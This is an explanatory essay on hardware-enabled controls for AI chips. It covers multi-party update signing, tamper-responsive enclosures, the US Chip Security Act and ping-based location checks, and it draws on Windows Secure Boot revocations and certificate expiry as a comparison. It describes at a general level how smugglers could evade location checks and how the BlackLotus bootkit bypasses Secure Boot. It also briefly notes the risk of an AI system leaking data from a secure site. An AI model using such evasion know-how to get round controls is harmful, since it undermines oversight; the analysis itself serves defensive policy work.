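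Extending the old version keeps its bugs as well as its rules. If the approvers agree on a security fix but disagree about a new rule in the same update, the vulnerability stays unpatched. They could avoid this by putting urgent fixes in separate updates, but those would still need every signature.

A lost key could make the situation permanent. The approvers can use an update to change the list of required signers, but if they must all sign that update too, a state that has lost its key can't help to replace it. Extensions would keep the chips running, but nobody could change their rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the design, listed stolen keys, deleted keys and faulty updates among the questions that still needed research.

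### Catching secret extensions

Requiring every chip to send a signed report of the version it is running is one way to catch a secret extension. Combined with protection against returning to an older version, these reports would expose any reporting chips that still use old rules. But a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit after moving them to a secret data centre. If the chips also needed licences, the authoriser could refuse to renew the licences of the missing chips, which would help to rebuild confidence if they really were lost.

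Aarne and Petrie also suggest making double signing impossible. Each approver would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number or date everything it signed and reject any request that conflicted with an earlier one. They leave the details to further research.

This safeguard has a serious weakness in the case of greatest concern, because a state that has learned to defeat the guarantee processors in its data centres may well be able to defeat the one that holds its key. Backups are also difficult. A spare copy of the key in a second device could sign a conflicting update unless the two devices shared a record of past signatures, but without a spare, a state whose device broke could permanently lose its ability to sign. The device would also need an emergency exception, because approvers who found a fault in a new update would have to replace it before it expired.

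### Accepting the veto, or dropping forced updates

States could instead choose to keep the veto. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which frontier AI research continues only while all the major powers consent, on the grounds that its consequences would be global. They think this could work if the veto covered only chips used for research and development. Chips that run finished models, especially in critical systems, would fall back to rules that kept them working but prevented their use for research.

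This would greatly reduce the harm from a deadlock, since a hospital could keep using its AI system while states negotiated. But it would do little about a state that had removed the controls from its own chips, because that state could still stop everyone else's research and continue its own. Aarne and Petrie also expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

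Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become looser. Owners would then want to install each update, so no update would need to expire and no deadlock could halt the chips. The initial rules would have to be very strict, perhaps banning all large computations except those on an approved list. Aarne and Petrie can imagine this after a major AI incident that convinced everyone of the danger but left its extent unclear. A ratchet would not suit normal times, because states would want to start with loose rules and tighten them as evidence came in. There would also be no way to force owners to patch security flaws.

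Petrie and colleagues describe a milder form of enforcement, the binding commitment, in which an owner places its chips under a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot lift them early. Without a renewal, the rules lapse when the period ends, so the scheme fails open if the parties can't agree. The parties would promise to renew some time before the end, so that a missed renewal would warn the others that somebody was preparing to leave. The warning is useful only if they have enough time left to react.

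### A fallback between halting and running

The restricted rules for deployment chips are an example of a baseline ruleset. Aarne and Petrie compare such a ruleset to a bill of rights for computing because no one can take away the permissions it grants.

The baseline could permit any computation on a small enough scale. In the 2024 version, a group of chips would agree on which of them belonged to the cluster, check that their combined speed was below a limit, and allow only slow communication with anything outside. The communication limit could be an average over several days, so that an owner could load data quickly at the start of a job. Permitting computation on this scale would add little risk, because anyone determined to misuse that much computing could probably assemble it from ordinary chips.

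The baseline could also permit particular jobs on clusters of any size. An authority would examine a job, such as a common scientific simulation or running a certain model with certain safeguards, and sign a permanent approval for it. If the approvers then failed to agree on an update, a clinic could keep using an approved model, but a company's large training run would stop. A longer grace period would instead let both continue until it expired.

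With a good baseline, an expired update would be much less serious, and Aarne and Petrie think states might no longer need a way to extend updates. Smaller states might also accept majority voting on new rules, since a state that disliked the result could fall back to the baseline.

However, a baseline is hard to build. The guarantee processors have to measure the size of a cluster even when its owner tries to disguise it, for instance by joining several small clusters with hidden devices. Someone also has to choose the limit. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a generous baseline leaves little for the rules to govern, while a very restrictive one is almost the same as having none. The right level will also change. If AI methods became twice as efficient every year, after three years a permitted cluster of 1,000 chips could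 do what used to take 8,000. Permanent approvals carry a similar risk, because people may discover how a model can be misused only after an authority has approved it.

Mistakes in the baseline are especially hard to fix because its main attraction is that nobody can revoke it. If the approvers could force owners to accept a new baseline, they could also impose a worse one, and the guarantee would mean little. If they can't, every flaw remains until the owner agrees to a patch. Honest owners would probably agree, but an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw would refuse, and could then let the normal rules expire so that the flawed baseline took effect. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside and suggest that a baseline may have to wait for later versions of the technology.

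### When the enclosure detects tampering

An expired update causes a lockdown that a new signature can end. In the strictest designs, the enclosure destroys the chip when it detects an attempt to break in.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between tamper evidence and tamper response. A tamper-evident enclosure records a break-in so that inspectors can find it later, using methods such as the seals and cameras they already use for nuclear materials. This is enough when inspectors can reach the chips and nobody has to prevent misuse immediately. If a state openly abandons an agreement and expels the inspectors, the device needs tamper response, which means it disables the chip before anyone can turn off the rules.

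A tamper-responsive enclosure might have walls containing a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when it is cut. Other sensors would look for lasers, radiation, voltage spikes and unusual temperatures. If the device detected an attack, it could send a destructive surge of voltage through the chip, ignite a reactive material on its surface, or set thousands or millions of antifuses, which are tiny connections that can't easily be undone. Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (February 2025) sets the requirement that a device under physical attack should "fail bricked".

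A less destructive response is to erase the device's secret keys. The chip could then no longer prove its identity or read its encrypted data, but a manufacturer might be able to inspect it and install new keys. However, an attacker who doesn't need the keys would still have a working AI chip.

The difference between tamper responses matters most when the alarm is false. Tamper evidence leads only to an inspection, while erasing the keys loses some data and may mean sending the chip back to the factory. Permanent disablement destroys the chip's usefulness, and the owner can't appeal. The decision also has to be automatic, since Petrie and Aarne want the sensors to react within milliseconds.

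Random false alarms would be tolerable if they were rare. A fleet of 100,000 chips in separate enclosures, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm per year, would lose about ten chips a year to false alarms. It would lose far more to ordinary breakdowns. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops.

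False alarms with a shared cause would be much worse than random ones. If the cooling failed in a building with 20,000 of those chips and the sudden heat triggered 5% of the enclosures, the owner would lose 1,000 chips in an afternoon, as many as random false alarms would destroy in a century. AI chips run much hotter than the small security devices that use such enclosures today, and the 2024 report warns that this may affect how engineers calibrate the sensors. The report's design would also trigger the tamper response whenever battery power failed, because otherwise an attacker could drain the battery. Batteries from the same batch age together, so chips forgotten in a warehouse could all destroy themselves over a few months.

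The designers aim to make false alarms rare, and the 2024 report requires that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response maliciously on a large scale. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor so that no remote command can set it off. That protects against a stolen signing key or a malicious update, but an attacker who took over a building's cooling controls might still trigger the sensors with heat.

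Permanent disablement is hard to justify in a data centre that inspectors can visit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device could regularly send a signal that all is well, and that inspectors could investigate any device that stopped sending it. A broken sensor would lead to an inspection instead of a disabled chip. For chips that inspectors cannot reach, destruction may be the only response that works, and their owners would have to accept some accidental losses.

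### Updates every ten minutes

Dalrymple's talk also sets conditions for how authorities may use the device. The policies that restrict computation must be public, apart from some confidential test data, and the authorities must have no secret way to shut down an owner's work. The group that approves policies must be able to change its own membership, so that more states can join an arrangement that begins with a few. It should also be able to permanently rule out certain future policies. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could support such permanent bans, because someone would first have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to check.

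These conditions protect well against a hidden kill switch but offer almost no protection against a refusal to sign, because a state that withholds its signature is using a power everyone knows it has.

Dalrymple also wants authorities to be able to update policies quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an AI catastrophe as it happened. A data centre could receive the updates by broadcast through a data diode, a device that lets information in but not out. Even a highly secure site could then follow the current rules without creating a channel through which an AI system might leak data.

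The effect of a broadcast outage depends on how long a chip may run without a fresh update, which Dalrymple does not specify. A broadcast service that worked 99.99% of the time would be down for about 53 minutes a year. If that downtime came as a single outage and each update lasted only ten minutes, every chip would be halted for over 40 minutes. If each update lasted three months, nobody would notice the outage.

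If each update lasted three days, short outages would be harmless, but, as with licences, an owner could disconnect the receiver and ignore an emergency order for up to three days. A baseline ruleset would make short lifetimes much less disruptive, since chips that missed an update could keep doing approved work and pause only the riskiest jobs.

Governments can't negotiate 144 times a day, so software or officials on duty would have to sign most of the updates. The signing keys would then be as exposed as frequently used licensing keys. The requirement that every state consent would also weaken, unless the automatic updates could only repeat or tighten rules the states had already approved.

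Fast updates would spread mistakes quickly too. Software companies often release an update to a small share of machines first and watch for problems. An emergency policy that reached every chip in ten minutes would skip that step, and a faulty one could halt them all before anyone noticed. The authorities could send a correction ten minutes later, unless the fault had also broken the part of the device that accepts updates.

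## Location checks that leave the chip running

The chips described in the last two sections halt when a licence or a set of rules expires. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies that export advanced AI chips to verify where the chips are. If a check failed, people would investigate while the chip kept running.

The bill is a response to smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate Tavenner cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and Feldgoise points out that each sale is a chance to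 divert it.

### How the bill changed

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Companies with export licences would have to report any "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce also had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to modify how illegally acquired chips function, and would then have to require any it judged appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that such modification could mean slowing a chip down or installing a kill switch.

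In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the bill's text and approved the new version 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted checks | Location verification by any feasible method | On-site audits, company attestations, ping-based checks or other methods | The same, and Commerce may vary them by region and company |
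| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What companies must report | Credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country, including signs of tampering | The same, but only if Commerce chooses to require it |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to modify illegally acquired chips | Nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch | The same |

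Under the original text of the Chip Security Act, a company whose chip had merely stopped answering could argue that it had no credible information to report. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which requires a report whenever the check fails to confirm that the chip is where it is allowed to be. The owner first gets a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. After that, the regulator must be told, but the chip keeps running. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, weakened the duty again by writing that the final rule "may include" such reports.

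*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for it, argues that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstates the clause, which says that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). If another law lets Commerce demand a kill switch, the clause doesn't take that power away, and the June text expressly preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Still, the bill has changed a lot since 2025. Huizenga's amendment drops the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, exempts chips inside the United States and doesn't let Commerce use the bill to demand physical changes to hardware.

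The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. Supporters wanted to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the final package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to this on 3 December, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. Until they do, it is unclear whether the Act will require companies to report a failed check or leave that decision to Commerce.

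### Timing a reply

A ping-based check uses how quickly a chip replies to estimate how far away it is. Satellite positioning would be simpler, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls.

Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a company in Malaysia. A trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur, called a landmark server, generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare a reply in advance.

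The server then works out how far away the chip could be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. A reply that takes t milliseconds therefore comes from at most 150 × t kilometres away. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur and can't be in mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds, and in practice more, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre.

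An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested network. Replies to several servers narrow down the location. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it wouldn't reveal that a company in Kuala Lumpur was renting its chips to a forbidden customer over the internet or had passed them to one in the same city.

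The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, warns that someone with physical access might extract it. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then answer every ping while the real chip worked in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead. In small-scale tests, they re-identified up to 100% of the chips this way.

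### When a chip does not answer

Most smugglers could block the pings instead of stealing a key. But many chips that haven't been smuggled will also fail to respond. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that ping-based checks offer little visibility while chips are in shipping or storage. After installation, a firewall may block the ping, a cable may break or the landmark server may be down. Some secure sites are air-gapped, or deliberately kept off the internet.

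One missed reply proves little about whether a chip has been smuggled. Suppose a regulator tracks a million installed chips, and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them and blocked their replies. If 3% of the legitimate chips are also unreachable on a given day, nearly 30,000 legitimate chips will fail to reply along with the 10,000 smuggled ones. Halting every chip that fails to reply would stop about three legitimate chips for every smuggled one.

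Now suppose the regulator waits a month, and nine in ten of the honest chips regain contact. About 3,000 honest chips and 10,000 smuggled ones are still missing, so more than three-quarters of the missing chips are smuggled. A missing chip is therefore much stronger evidence of smuggling than it was a month earlier, and no honest owner has lost any computing. The smugglers have had another month of use, but under a report-only scheme they would keep the chips anyway.

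The regulator can also use evidence that isn't available to the chip. If 5,000 chips at one address stop responding in the same minute, and the local network company confirms a cut cable, there is little to investigate. If 64 chips left a distributor's warehouse in spring and have never come online, somebody should visit the buyer. IAPS suggests using pings for initial detection, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong.

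An honest owner whose chip fails a location check faces paperwork and perhaps an inspection. If the regulator remains suspicious, the owner may also find it harder to buy more chips, which could be a serious loss for a cloud company. But the chips keep running while the owner disputes the result.

A common-mode failure does far less damage here than under licensing. If the landmark servers' certificate expired, every chip could fail its check on the same day, but none would stop running. The regulator would be unable to verify the chips' locations until somebody renewed the certificate, and smugglers might use the gap to move chips, which would lead to some extra wrongful runs.

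Air-gapped sites need a different check. The CAIS Action Fund points to the bill's option of periodic on-site audits, which require no connection. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so a buyer could borrow chips for the day or hide evidence. A smuggler could also claim to run an air-gapped site to avoid the pings. Random audits would make both tricks much riskier.

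### What the checks would cost and catch

In September 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a paper on whether location checks are worth having. They compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of electronic geolocation. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria.

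The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of pings and inspections. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is strong evidence in favour of using pings to search a large fleet, but a missing reply doesn't prove that chips have been diverted, so someone still has to check whether they are there. CSET recommends inspections for this follow-up.

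CSET describes the cost of a ping-based system as feasible but "non-trivial". An earlier IAPS proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, was more optimistic, estimating that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Even if the cost were many times higher, it would be small compared with the value of the smuggled chips. At an assumed $25,000 each, 450,000 chips would be worth over $11 billion.

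The benefits are harder to estimate. Location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. This would deter some smugglers, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how many. CSET also thinks the debate has paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings, which limit their net value.

CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and checking that it is there, whoever owns it. Otherwise, when a chip has passed through several companies, each can claim that another was responsible for it. The body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls), the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would have a certified third party run the servers, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest in looking for evidence against its own customers.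 Companies could choose their own method at first, and the bureau could mandate the best one after a trial period.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA published its objection to kill switches in August 2025, while Congress was still considering the original bill, which included a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. NVIDIA mainly argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure. It says good security relies on layers, so that no one flaw can shut down a system, whereas an attacker who captured a kill switch could use it on every chip. NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It does not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

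NVIDIA compares a kill switch to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way for the government to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA argues that the back door undermined users' trust. The comparison is imperfect, because a kill switch threatens people's ability to work rather than their privacy, but both depend on someone guarding a very valuable secret.

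The argument is convincing against a switch that one key controls across the whole fleet, but it is weak against location checks. An attacker who took over the landmark servers could make honest chips look missing, or smuggled chips look present, but couldn't turn any chips off.

The drawback is that a check that only reports can't stop a smuggled chip if its holder ignores the regulator. Someone running stolen accelerators in Shenzhen has no reason to answer an American agency, and the agency's inspectors can't enter the site. The chip may work for years after the regulator correctly concludes that it was smuggled, whereas a chip on a four-day licence would stop within four days once the regulator stopped renewing it.

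A report can still help investigators find the distributor who sold the chip, and Feldgoise describes the goal of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion. Reporting therefore suits smuggling that builds up over many shipments, where catching a seller this year prevents diversion next year. It would be nearly useless if a government needed particular chips to stop within days.

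Industry also objected to the milder bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the remark from an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

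NVIDIA's own products support Foster's version. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. By late November 2026 it was planning location verification for AI cloud companies outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News, but had given no start date. The association may have a better case for the word "untested", since nobody has run such checks across a whole export market with smugglers trying to defeat them.

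Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. This would bring back the risk of wrongful halts.

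## Windows Secure Boot when its keys are revoked or expire

Licensed AI chips exist only as proposals, but most personal computers already contain a check that can stop them from starting. When a PC starts, Secure Boot checks the signature on any software set to load before the operating system, and blocks the software if its signature doesn't match a trusted key. Its main purpose is to keep out bootkits, malicious programs that load first and can then hide from antivirus software.

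Secure Boot is the closest thing personal computers have to a single root of trust, and it has recently had both a revocation and an expiry. A PC blocks software from a revoked signer, but it starts as usual if the signer's certificate has only expired.

### Who decides what a PC may run

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes the hierarchy of keys in the PC's firmware. The platform key, at the top, usually belongs to the manufacturer and authorises changes to the key-exchange keys below it, one of which belongs to Microsoft. Anyone who holds a key-exchange key can change the list of allowed signers (DB) and the list of revoked signers and programs (DBX).

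To start Windows, the firmware follows the trust chain of the boot manager, the program that loads the operating system, up to a certificate in DB. According to Garrett's *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you*, the boot manager runs if the chain is valid, unless DBX lists the boot manager or a certificate in the chain.

Dell, HP and Lenovo each have their own platform keys, so Secure Boot doesn't strictly have a single root. But every Windows PC has carried the same Microsoft certificates since Windows first supported Secure Boot. Microsoft also signs the drivers stored on graphics and network cards, and a small program called shim that lets Linux start on the same machines. A mistake with one Microsoft certificate could therefore leave computers from every manufacturer unable to start, including some that don't run Windows.

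Separate platform keys should limit the damage from a theft. But manufacturers shipped more than 813 PC models with test keys marked "DO NOT TRUST", and the keys later leaked on GitHub, according to the firmware security company Eclypsium. Anyone with a leaked key can add their own key-exchange key to an affected PC and then put malware on its list of allowed software.

### BootHole

In 2020 two Eclypsium researchers, Mickey Shkatov and Jesse Michael, disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB2, the program that starts most Linux systems. ADMIN Magazine's *Boothole Patched for CentOS* (2020) explains that GRUB2 reads its settings from a file, and that many devices don't check the file's signature. An attacker who could edit the file could take control before the operating system loaded, even with Secure Boot turned on.

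A corrected GRUB2 was not enough, because the old version still had a valid signature. An attacker could copy it onto a fully patched machine, or onto a Windows PC that accepted Linux software. The complete remedy was to add the vulnerable versions to DBX, but everyone who used them needed a replacement first, or their computers would not start.

The replacements caused the trouble. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, issued new copies of GRUB2, shim and the Linux kernel with new keys. By 31 July 2020, some users' machines no longer started after the update, according to PAjamian's (2020) Slashdot post, *Red Hat Security Update Renders Systems Unbootable*. Red Hat advised customers not to install the packages. Red Hat's *System hangs after POST and the grub menu never loads* blames a bug in shim, and Qualys' *Red Hat Update for BootHole Vulnerability Renders Systems Unbootable*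 (2020) reported on 1 August that corrected packages were out. But a computer that hangs before its start menu appears can't download a correction, so somebody had to repair each one by hand.

BootHole is evidence that preparing to revoke a key can be dangerous, but only weak evidence that the revocation itself is, because the revocation list was not at fault. Before an authority can safely revoke something in wide use, it has to distribute a replacement everywhere, and a bug in the replacement can halt honest users' machines even if the revocation is correct.

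### BlackLotus and the old boot managers

BlackLotus is a bootkit that bypasses Secure Boot. An attacker with administrator rights or physical access replaces the PC's boot manager with an older Microsoft version that has a known flaw. The firmware accepts it because Microsoft signed it. BlackLotus then loads its own code and turns off Windows protections such as BitLocker, which encrypts the disk.

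Microsoft released its first fix for the flaw, CVE-2023-24932, in May 2023. The fix blocked old boot managers by version number and added those that the version check didn't cover to DBX. Microsoft then found several ways around the block. *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* (Ogbuanya, 2024) explains that in April 2024 Microsoft planned to revoke the 2011 certificate used to sign all the bad boot managers instead of listing them one at a time.

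This is much more thorough, but it also rejects every harmless boot manager from the previous decade or so, including many on recovery disks and USB sticks. Suppose a company revokes the certificate on its laptops, and a month later one of the laptops breaks. A technician brings the recovery stick that has worked since 2021, and the laptop refuses it for the same reason it would refuse BlackLotus.

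The problem is worse for companies that start their PCs over a network, because those PCs load a shared boot manager from a server. A PC without the new certificate rejects a boot manager signed only under that certificate, and a PC that has revoked the old certificate rejects the old boot manager. The company can't switch the server to the new boot manager until every PC that starts from it has the new certificate, so one PC without it can delay the update for all the others.

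Administrators first add the 2023 certificate to DB, then install a boot manager signed with it, update their recovery media, and only then add the 2011 certificate to DBX. The last step stores a minimum version number in the firmware, so that newer boot managers later found to be flawed won't run. Whenever Microsoft raises that number, people have to update their recovery media again. Windows enforces the order of these steps, but Ogbuanya warns that if someone bypasses it by hand and revokes the old certificate first, their PC won't start.

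Reformatting the disk doesn't undo the revocation, because the revocation list is stored in the firmware. Firmware varies widely, and Microsoft says it cannot test every combination of firmware and hardware. Some HP computers needed new firmware first, as did PCs with Qualcomm processors. Some virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one) failed to start after the change. Where Microsoft knows of a fault, it usually blocks the revocation, which keeps the computer working but leaves it open to BlackLotus.

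All this explains the slow timetable in Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which the company has revised many times.

| Date | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| 9 May 2023 | Released a fix that was off by default and took several manual steps to turn on |
| 11 July 2023 | Simplified the steps |
| 9 April 2024 | Offered revocation of the whole 2011 certificate, for testing |
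| 9 July 2024 | Asked customers to start deploying it, and added the minimum version number |
| January 2026 | Passed the earliest date it had given for compulsory revocation |
| Late August 2026 | Still had no date for compulsory revocation |

Microsoft promises at least six months' notice before it makes the revocation compulsory. It had given none by late August 2026, so the change should not come before late February 2027, almost four years after the first fix. It may not come at all. In March 2026 a customer asked about revoking the 2011 certificates on an event page by Angeles (2026). Microsoft's Jason Sandys replied that there were no plans to do so, and that it would "completely break Windows" unless Microsoft first updated and re-signed every critical startup component. However, the support page still describes a future phase in which Windows revokes the certificate automatically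 and nobody can opt out.

The delay is defensible for BlackLotus because an attacker needs substantial control over a PC before using the flaw, whereas a botched revocation could stop PCs that nobody has attacked. But if someone stole the private key behind the 2011 certificate, they could sign any number of new bootkits, and Microsoft would have to choose between accepting them and stopping every PC that still depended on the certificate. A regulator with one key for all AI chips would face the same choice if that key were stolen, until most chips had a replacement key.

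If a revocation stops a PC from starting, the owner can turn off Secure Boot in the firmware menu, reset the keys to the factory settings, repair Windows and turn Secure Boot on again. This is acceptable because Secure Boot mostly protects owners from other people. A governance chip could not offer the same override, because the chip is meant to restrict its owner and a smuggler would use the override too. An honest data centre operator hit by a mistaken revocation would therefore have to wait for the authoriser to correct it.

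### The certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft issued the original certificates in 2011, and they expired within four months of one another in 2026.

| 2011 certificate | Expired | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's key-exchange certificate | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and revoked lists |
| Certificate for other companies' software | 27 June 2026 | Linux's shim, and drivers on graphics and network cards |
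| Windows production certificate | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot manager |

Nothing stopped working on any of these dates. Five days after the last expiry, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that PCs without the 2023 replacement certificates were still starting.

Garrett had predicted this in 2025, because the firmware doesn't enforce expiry dates. Many Linux machines were already booting with an expired certificate. The copy of shim in Fedora Linux depended on a certificate that Microsoft issued in 2023 and that expired in 2024.

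Garrett explains that a computer depends on some other source for the time and can't be sure that source is right. If a PC's clock battery died and the date jumped to 2040, firmware that enforced expiry would reject the driver on the graphics card. The screen would stay black, so the owner couldn't see the menu for correcting the clock. Browsers do enforce the dates on websites' certificates, but the computer still works when a browser rejects a website.

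Enforcing the expiry dates would have been very disruptive in 2026, even on PCs with correct clocks. After 27 June, many PCs would have rejected their graphics cards' drivers, because the driver on a card from 2020 has the old signature even if the PC has new certificates. After 19 October, a company that had updated 99% of its 50,000 PCs would have had 500 that could no longer start Windows.

Governance chips with an expiry date would need to avoid both problems. Counting operations, as Petrie's licences do, would deal with the clock, but replacements would still have to arrive on time. Microsoft knew about this deadline for 15 years and still didn't reach every machine, while the chips Aarne and Petrie describe for enforcing international rules would need a new update every three months. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a data centre's accelerators are far more uniform than the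 world's PCs, and people who replace something every quarter get better at it. Still, it suggests that in any fleet of mixed ages, some machines will miss the deadline.

### Revocation lists that no longer change

A PC whose Secure Boot certificates have expired keeps working, but Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls this a "degraded security state". The PC can still install ordinary Windows updates, but not new versions of the boot manager or additions to the revocation list.

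After a certificate expires, Microsoft stops using it to sign anything new, but PCs continue to trust it. Microsoft therefore signs additions to the revoked list with the 2023 key-exchange key. If researchers discover another flawed boot manager in 2027, Microsoft will sign an entry that revokes it, and PCs with the 2023 key will add the entry to their lists. A PC with only the 2011 key can't verify the signature, so it will reject the entry and continue to accept the flawed boot manager.

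A PC fails closed when it rejects a revocation entry that it can't verify, but the effect is to let more software run, because the entry would have blocked some of it. Expiry therefore stops new revocations from taking effect on the machines that missed the update. Designers of governance chips could easily make the same mistake, because a chip that keeps running with an expired key would also miss any order to stop trusting a stolen key.

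The machines that missed the update are often the ones that get the least attention, and an attacker with a bootkit would look for them first. Unsupported versions of Windows don't receive the new certificates, so most Windows 10 PCs won't get them unless their owners joined the extended support programme. Dell will not issue the necessary firmware for its 12th- and 13th-generation PowerEdge servers, according to Eclypsium, so those depend on Windows Update alone. On networks without an internet connection, somebody has to update the machines by hand.

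The manufacturer can also delay a replacement. A new key-exchange key needs a signature from the PC's platform key, which Microsoft doesn't have. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) notes that the update usually fails at this step when no such signature exists for the device. The PC may then have the new certificates in its allowed list, so it can start new software, but be unable to update its revoked list. Separate roots limit the damage from one stolen key, but many organisations then have to cooperate to replace a shared key.

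A PC can install the new certificates after the old ones expire, provided that it can still start Windows and install updates, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025). Eclypsium, which sells a tool for finding machines without the new certificates, therefore overstates the problem when it calls the gap permanent for anyone who missed the deadline. Windows Latest reports that revocations Microsoft signed before the deadline still work, so an owner who missed it can still apply the BlackLotus revocation, but must install the new key before receiving new ones.

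A home PC owner who never installs a revocation mostly puts themselves at risk. On a governance chip, skipping revocations would be a way to evade the rules, so the chips Aarne and Petrie describe lock down when an update expires. Secure Boot's gentler kind of expiry avoids halting many machines at once, but it gives someone who prefers the old rules no reason to update.

### How the replacement went

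Microsoft's announcements don't give a reliable count of the PCs that received the new certificates. In February 2026 the company said that almost all devices shipped in 2025 already had them, along with many built since 2024. In early June its engineers said that the "vast majority" of systems with available diagnostic data would qualify for the automatic update. That covers eligible PCs whether or not they had finished updating, and leaves out those that send Microsoft no data. On the day the first certificate expired, Microsoft's *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) said only that "many" individuals and organisations had updated successfully.

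Microsoft rolled out the certificates carefully. It shipped them with its May 2025 updates but didn't apply them automatically. It grouped PCs by model and firmware, monitored the change in each group, and in January 2026 began updating the groups in which it had high confidence. It added more groups in February and many more in June. It paused the update for any group where it detected a firmware problem.

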